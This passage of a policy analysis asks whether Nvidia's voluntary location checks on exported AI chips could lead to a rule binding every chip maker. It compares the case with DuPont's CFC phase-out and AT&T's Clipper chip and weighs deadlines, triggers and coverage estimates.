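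The argument is stronger on incentives, because a company bound by a rule may want its rivals bound too. Suppose the checks cost Nvidia $10 million a year, and it loses another $500 million a year in profit because some foreign buyers move to AMD. A law that put the same duty on AMD could recover the $500 million. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the Gain AI Act in 2025, according to Eastland. In this example, spending the same amount to lobby for a law binding AMD would pay for itself if it raised the law's chance of passing by one percentage point.

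However, Nvidia would recover $510 million by dropping the checks, without any lobbying. It would therefore have a reason to campaign for a general rule only if it had no easier way to escape the checks, which could be the case if the law required them but not if they were company policy.

Starting with Nvidia could also weaken the objection that location checks are unproven. Trade associations said that the technology must be "validated at a global deployment scale" before a law took effect. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the associations opposed deployment and then cited the lack of it as evidence against the technology. Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds could provide the missing deployment evidence for its own chips, though not for AMD's.

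### How a company's own measures can prevent a law

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) modelled the opposite effect in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. People campaign for a law only if it would improve on what they already have by enough to justify the money and effort. A company can prevent a campaign by voluntarily offering enough that the remaining improvement would not justify one.

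For example, suppose supporters of a chip law value it at 100 and a campaign would cost them 60. If chip makers do nothing, supporters gain 40 by campaigning. If the makers offer voluntary checks worth 50 to supporters, the law would add only 50, which is less than the campaign costs, so supporters don't campaign. They are also better off, with a gain of 50 instead of 40. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identified conditions under which voluntary measures benefit both sides in this way. The researchers also tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases more where the threat was greater.

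The benefit to supporters depends on Nvidia keeping its promise. If Nvidia dropped its checks after the campaign had dispersed, supporters would have nothing and would have to spend another 60 to start again. Nvidia's management can withdraw the policy at any time, so lawmakers have good reason to value it much less than an equivalent law.

AMD has its own reason to prefer that the process stop at Nvidia, since it would keep any buyers who had switched and avoid the work of adding the feature. The two companies are now on the same side because the bills before Congress would bind both. In September 2026 they were urging the Trump administration to get chip restrictions dropped from the defence bill and seeking changes to the Chip Security Act, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, which relays a Politico report. A duty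 on Nvidia alone might split them. This is probably the best political argument for starting with Nvidia, though AMD would then fight harder against any extension.

Attention can also fade before anyone takes the next step. The economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) how public alarm about a problem rises suddenly, then fades as people realise what a solution would cost. In 2025 Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that location checks made sense only while the US government cared about restricting China's access to chips, and that this concern "may not exist for much longer". A year later a scandal pushed Congress the other way. Political interest can return, but nobody can schedule it, so a scheme with no date for its next step has to wait for another scandal.

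### DuPont and the limits on CFCs

DuPont, an American chemical company, is the most encouraging precedent. It was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans, with about a quarter of the total. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978.

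After that step, the American rule stayed roughly the same for about eight years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered wider limits but did not adopt them, and DuPont cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s.

In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had also sued the EPA, which agreed in a settlement to decide on further regulation by 1987. American producers now feared strict rules at home while their competitors in Europe and Japan carried on as before, as Richard Benedick, who led the US negotiators, describes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFCs, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

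DuPont could also expect to profit from a worldwide limit on CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that CFCs had become a low-profit commodity and that a limit would create a market for more expensive substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to supply. CFCs were only about 2% of its sales, so it could afford to lose them.

DuPont's support still had limits. In early March 1988 it turned down three senators' request to stop making CFCs. Later that month, after a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere too, the company announced that it would phase them out.

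The episode supports the idea that a company facing a duty will want its rivals to share it. But the 1978 ban covered every American producer, and the later step extended limits from one country to others, so the episode doesn't show a rule for one company spreading to an industry. The closest equivalent for chips would be a US rule covering Nvidia and AMD, which both companies then wanted other governments to apply to Huawei.

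### AT&T and the Clipper chip

In the early 1990s AT&T planned to sell a device that encrypted telephone calls. The US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded the company to use a government-designed chip called Clipper. Each chip had a unique key. Two federal agencies would each hold half of it, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to decode calls. The White House announced Clipper on 16 April 1993, and AT&T said the same day that it would use the chip in its device.

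The government hoped other manufacturers would follow AT&T. It bought thousands of AT&T's devices to create a market, and in February 1994 it made Clipper's method a voluntary federal standard. Of about 320 comments on the proposed standard, only two supported it. No other company brought out a telephone that used Clipper.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that users could block the government's access. Each call carried a block of data that let investigators identify the key, and the receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to check that the block was valid. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until the chip accepted a false one. Blaze estimated that this would take about 42 minutes on average with the hardware he tested. The scheme was effectively abandoned by 1996.

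Opponents of the Chip Security Act have compared it with Clipper. The CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks need only a software update, cannot read the data on a chip, and would remain under the companies' control, whereas Clipper was a classified government programme. These differences address the fear that the government could read customers' data, but not the commercial problem that Clipper's buyers got a feature that helped somebody else and could easily buy a product without it. Foreign buyers had even less reason to want a telephone whose keys the US government held.

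### What the two cases had in common with Nvidia's

| Condition | DuPont, 1986–87 | AT&T, 1993–94 | Nvidia, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were rivals likely to face the same rule? | Yes, through a treaty under negotiation | No, the standard was voluntary | Yes, if the defence bill passes with the Chip Security Act |
| Could the company free itself? | Not from the 1978 ban, and more US rules were likely | Yes | Yes |
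| What did customers lose? | They paid more for substitutes | The government could decode their calls | Nvidia and auditors can learn where their chips are |
| Could customers go elsewhere? | Yes, until the treaty restricted trade | Yes, including to free software | Yes, to AMD, in limited quantities |
| What did the company stand to gain? | A market for substitutes | Government orders | A better reputation in Washington, and perhaps easier exports |

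The likelihood of a rule covering every company seems to have mattered most. DuPont changed its position when a general rule looked likely, and AT&T's competitors ignored Clipper because nothing required them to adopt it. Two cases cannot prove this, and they differ in many other ways. Public evidence that CFCs caused harm was growing in the 1980s, while Clipper's supporters mostly had to ask the public to trust them.

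By this measure, Nvidia's position in late 2026 is closer to DuPont's, though the pressure comes from Congress rather than from anything Nvidia has started. Its offer to customers is closer to AT&T's, because a data centre gains nothing from proving its location unless doing so helps it buy more chips.

### The Gain AI Act and Nvidia's change of position

The Gain AI Act shows how the industry behaves before any company is bound by a rule. It would have required chip makers to fill outstanding American orders before exporting their most advanced chips, and barred them from offering better prices abroad, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) reports that the Senate passed it on 9 October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill.

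The Semiconductor Industry Association urged the leaders of both chambers to remove the GAIN AI Act, according to Punchbowl News' *Chip industry fights ‘America First’ export control proposal*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, asked Republican senators to drop it, and the administration feared that it would undermine a strategy of selling American chips around the world, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). By 3 December lawmakers had left it out of the final text. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* calls this a loss for some of the large American cloud companies, which are Nvidia's biggest customers and would have been served before Chinese buyers. The measure failed despite these wealthy beneficiaries because the White House and the chip makers both opposed it.

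The victory lasted a year, until Senator Jim Banks returned with the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months rather than only putting American customers first. By July 2026 senior senators had agreed to attach both it and the Chip Security Act to the defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Banks's office. A general rule can evidently return after a defeat even if no one-company scheme has come first.

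Nvidia changed its position late. In early October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that officials and journalists had found only an "insignificant" diversion of controlled products, tiny compared with the computing power China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). About eight weeks later it made tracking compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Its technology had not changed much in those weeks, but the political threat had grown. Huang had resigned over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and the Democrats had won control of Congress. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes sponsors of all three chip bills using the scandal to call for their passage.

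Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory predicts this. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report, says the requirement "could help address" some lawmakers' concerns, but it did not stop Senator Tim Scott from clearing the Chip Security Act three days after the announcement. The theory suggests this was because supporters had already written the bills, won committee votes and attached the text to legislation that passes every year, so finishing would take little more effort. In terms of the earlier example, they had spent most of the 60 before Nvidia offered its 50. A similar offer in early 2026 might have worked better.

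Nvidia could still weaken the law after it passes. The Commerce Department would begin by assessing possible mechanisms, and Nvidia could argue that its foreign neoclouds already comply and that nothing stricter is necessary. This would be quieter than a campaign against the bill, and the public would probably have stopped paying attention by then.

There is also some evidence for the more hopeful account. Nvidia now supports a law to back the remote-access rules, and TechRadar reports that it intends to coordinate with other technology companies as those rules develop. Since the rules already bind Nvidia, it has a reason to want them clear and equally binding on its competitors. But reports of the announcement do not mention Nvidia asking for location checks on other makers' chips, and its own commitment to check chip locations is still voluntary.

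### Chinese regulators and the cost of going first

A company that goes first can lose customers before it has done anything. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. It also cited American lawmakers' call for tracking on exported chips. The regulator summoned Nvidia even though the company had not released a location check and the lawmakers' bill also covered AMD.

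China has its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips and may have used the tracking proposals as a convenient justification, so it is impossible to tell how many sales Nvidia lost because of them. Nvidia now has few data-centre sales left to lose in China, where its revenue from that business is close to zero. Buyers elsewhere may still share China's suspicion of tracked chips. Transformer reports a concern that tracking could drive foreign customers to Huawei, which would defeat its purpose.

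When only Nvidia's chips have the feature, a buyer who objects can switch to AMD and stay with an American supplier. If every American maker's chips had it, the buyer would have to turn to Huawei, which makes much less computing power. AMD's output limits how much business Nvidia could lose. In the last quarter of 2025, AMD shipped less than 8% as many H100-equivalents as Nvidia. Even if AMD doubled its output and sold all the extra chips to Nvidia's customers, Nvidia would lose less than a twelfth of its volume. That would still be billions of dollars a year, far more than the cost of the firmware.

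Nvidia has reduced buyers' resistance to its software by describing it differently to different audiences. It marketed the software to customers as a way to manage large groups of chips, as The Decoder notes, and now presents it to Congress as a safeguard against smuggling. Customers who read both descriptions may trust the next one less. A government that wants Nvidia to go first could instead offer something in return, such as faster licences for enrolled customers, which would give buyers a reason to request a feature they dislike.

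### Devices that commit governments to the next step

Both precedents suggest that a scheme spreads when its sponsors make the next step happen by default. The Montreal Protocol used three of at least four ways to do this: fixed dates, a threshold and compulsory reporting.

The simplest way to extend a Nvidia-only scheme to other makers is to publish a rule that every chip in category 3A090 must pass the same test from a fixed date, such as 1 January 2029. The Montreal Protocol used fixed dates in this way, with a freeze on CFCs in 1989 and further cuts in 1993 and 1998. A scheduled date can also keep a scheme going after a bad start. In the European Union's carbon market, governments handed out too many permits during the trial period from 2005 to 2007, and the price fell almost to zero. The second period still began in 2008 because the original law had scheduled it.

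Officials can postpone a deadline, so the rule also needs a consequence for missing it. In 1984 Congress told the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste and wrote in a ban on burying untreated waste that would take effect automatically if the agency was late. Industry, which usually gains from delay, then needed the EPA to finish on time, and the agency largely did. A chip law could bar a maker's exports after the deadline unless BIS had approved that maker's location check. AMD would then press BIS to approve a method instead of asking for more study.

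**A trigger tied to computing power.** A rule could bind any other designer once its annual exports passed a set number of H100-equivalents. If AMD exports a quarter of its output, its exports in late 2025 were running at about 226,000 H100-equivalents a year. A trigger of 200,000 would bind AMD at once, so the rule would never cover Nvidia alone. A trigger of 500,000 would bind it about ten months later if its exports doubled every nine months, as the computing power sold by the whole market does. As chips became more powerful, makers would reach the trigger with fewer of them. This is an advantage over a fixed count of chips, which would let a small maker of powerful chips escape. BIS would need export figures from every designer and would have to add together the sales of related companies.

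The Montreal Protocol used a similar trigger. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made staying out less profitable.

The duty on Nvidia could end after three years unless BIS or Congress extended it to other chip makers. This would prevent a permanent rule about one company. But if expiry only lifted the duty, the scheme would be more likely to end than to spread. Nvidia and AMD might both wait for it to expire, since Nvidia would be rid of the duty and AMD would never face it. Nvidia would have a reason to lobby for the extension only if expiry also took away something it values, such as easier licences for enrolled customers.

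Regularly publishing the scheme's effective coverage would show whether it had stalled, but would not oblige anyone to act. The figures would be more useful with a trigger, such as a clause extending the duty to other chip makers if effective coverage is still below 10% after two years. Neither Nvidia nor AMD should calculate the figure, because Nvidia could profit from a low one that brought AMD into the scheme, and AMD could profit from a high one that kept it out.

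Nvidia cannot adopt any of these devices on behalf of its rivals, but BIS could write them into a public rule, or Congress could write them into a statute. A statute would be the more reliable commitment because a later administration could rescind BIS's rule, as happened to most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Compared with a vendor-neutral rule phased in

An Nvidia-first scheme with a fixed date and an automatic consequence is very close to a vendor-neutral rule that takes effect in stages, because under either one AMD would know its duty and deadline from the start. They still differ in how quickly they can begin and how easily someone can stop them.

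| | Nvidia-first scheme with binding devices | Vendor-neutral rule phased in |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | BIS can bind Nvidia within weeks by letter, but needs a public rule to commit itself to the next step | The June version of the Chip Security Act allows a year after enactment, while BIS could act sooner under its existing powers |
| Direct cost at the start | One firmware update and one landmark network, perhaps $3.5 million to $13.5 million in the first year | Up to five of each, unless the makers share a network |
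| Competition | Some foreign buyers may choose AMD until its deadline | Little change among American makers |
| Reversibility | BIS can withdraw a letter quickly, and a failure affects one company | A statute needs repeal, though officials can weaken or postpone the rules under it |
| Most it could cover | About 66% of AI computing power at first, then about 97% | About 97% once fully in force |

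The 97% is the nominal coverage of every maker in Voronoi's ranking except Huawei, which US rules cannot oblige to add a feature.

The costs are too small to decide the matter, so the comparison depends mainly on the chance of getting a general rule. Suppose a general rule would take one year to write and then cover 97%. If it has a 90% chance of adoption, waiting for it gives average expected coverage of about 79% over ten years (90% × 9/10 × 97%). If BIS instead starts with Nvidia immediately while supporters still pursue the general rule, average coverage over the same period is about 94% when they succeed and 66% when they fail. Starting with Nvidia would be worse only if it cut the chance of a general rule from 90% to below about 45%.

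That result assumes that Nvidia's duty lasts all ten years. If Nvidia or BIS dropped it after two years and no general rule followed, average coverage would be only 13%. Starting with Nvidia would then be worse if it cut the chance of a general rule from 90% to below about 81%, which the promise of voluntary measures could plausibly do. A first step that is easy to reverse is therefore worth taking only if it barely weakens the campaign for a law, though a lasting one could be worth taking even if it distracted from that campaign.

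The calculation counts partial coverage as partly useful, which is reasonable for catching smugglers. But a limit on large training runs achieves almost nothing on its own if it leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips. Its main value would be in making a rule for every chip maker more likely, and it would be a loss if it made that rule less likely.

In early December 2026 a general rule looked likely, because the last negotiator had cleared the Chip Security Act. If the act becomes law, Nvidia's requirement will be an early stage of a vendor-neutral rule. If Congress or the president drops it, BIS could still require the checks as a condition of Nvidia's licences, but it should announce at the same time when they will apply to AMD and the other makers, while lawmakers are still watching.
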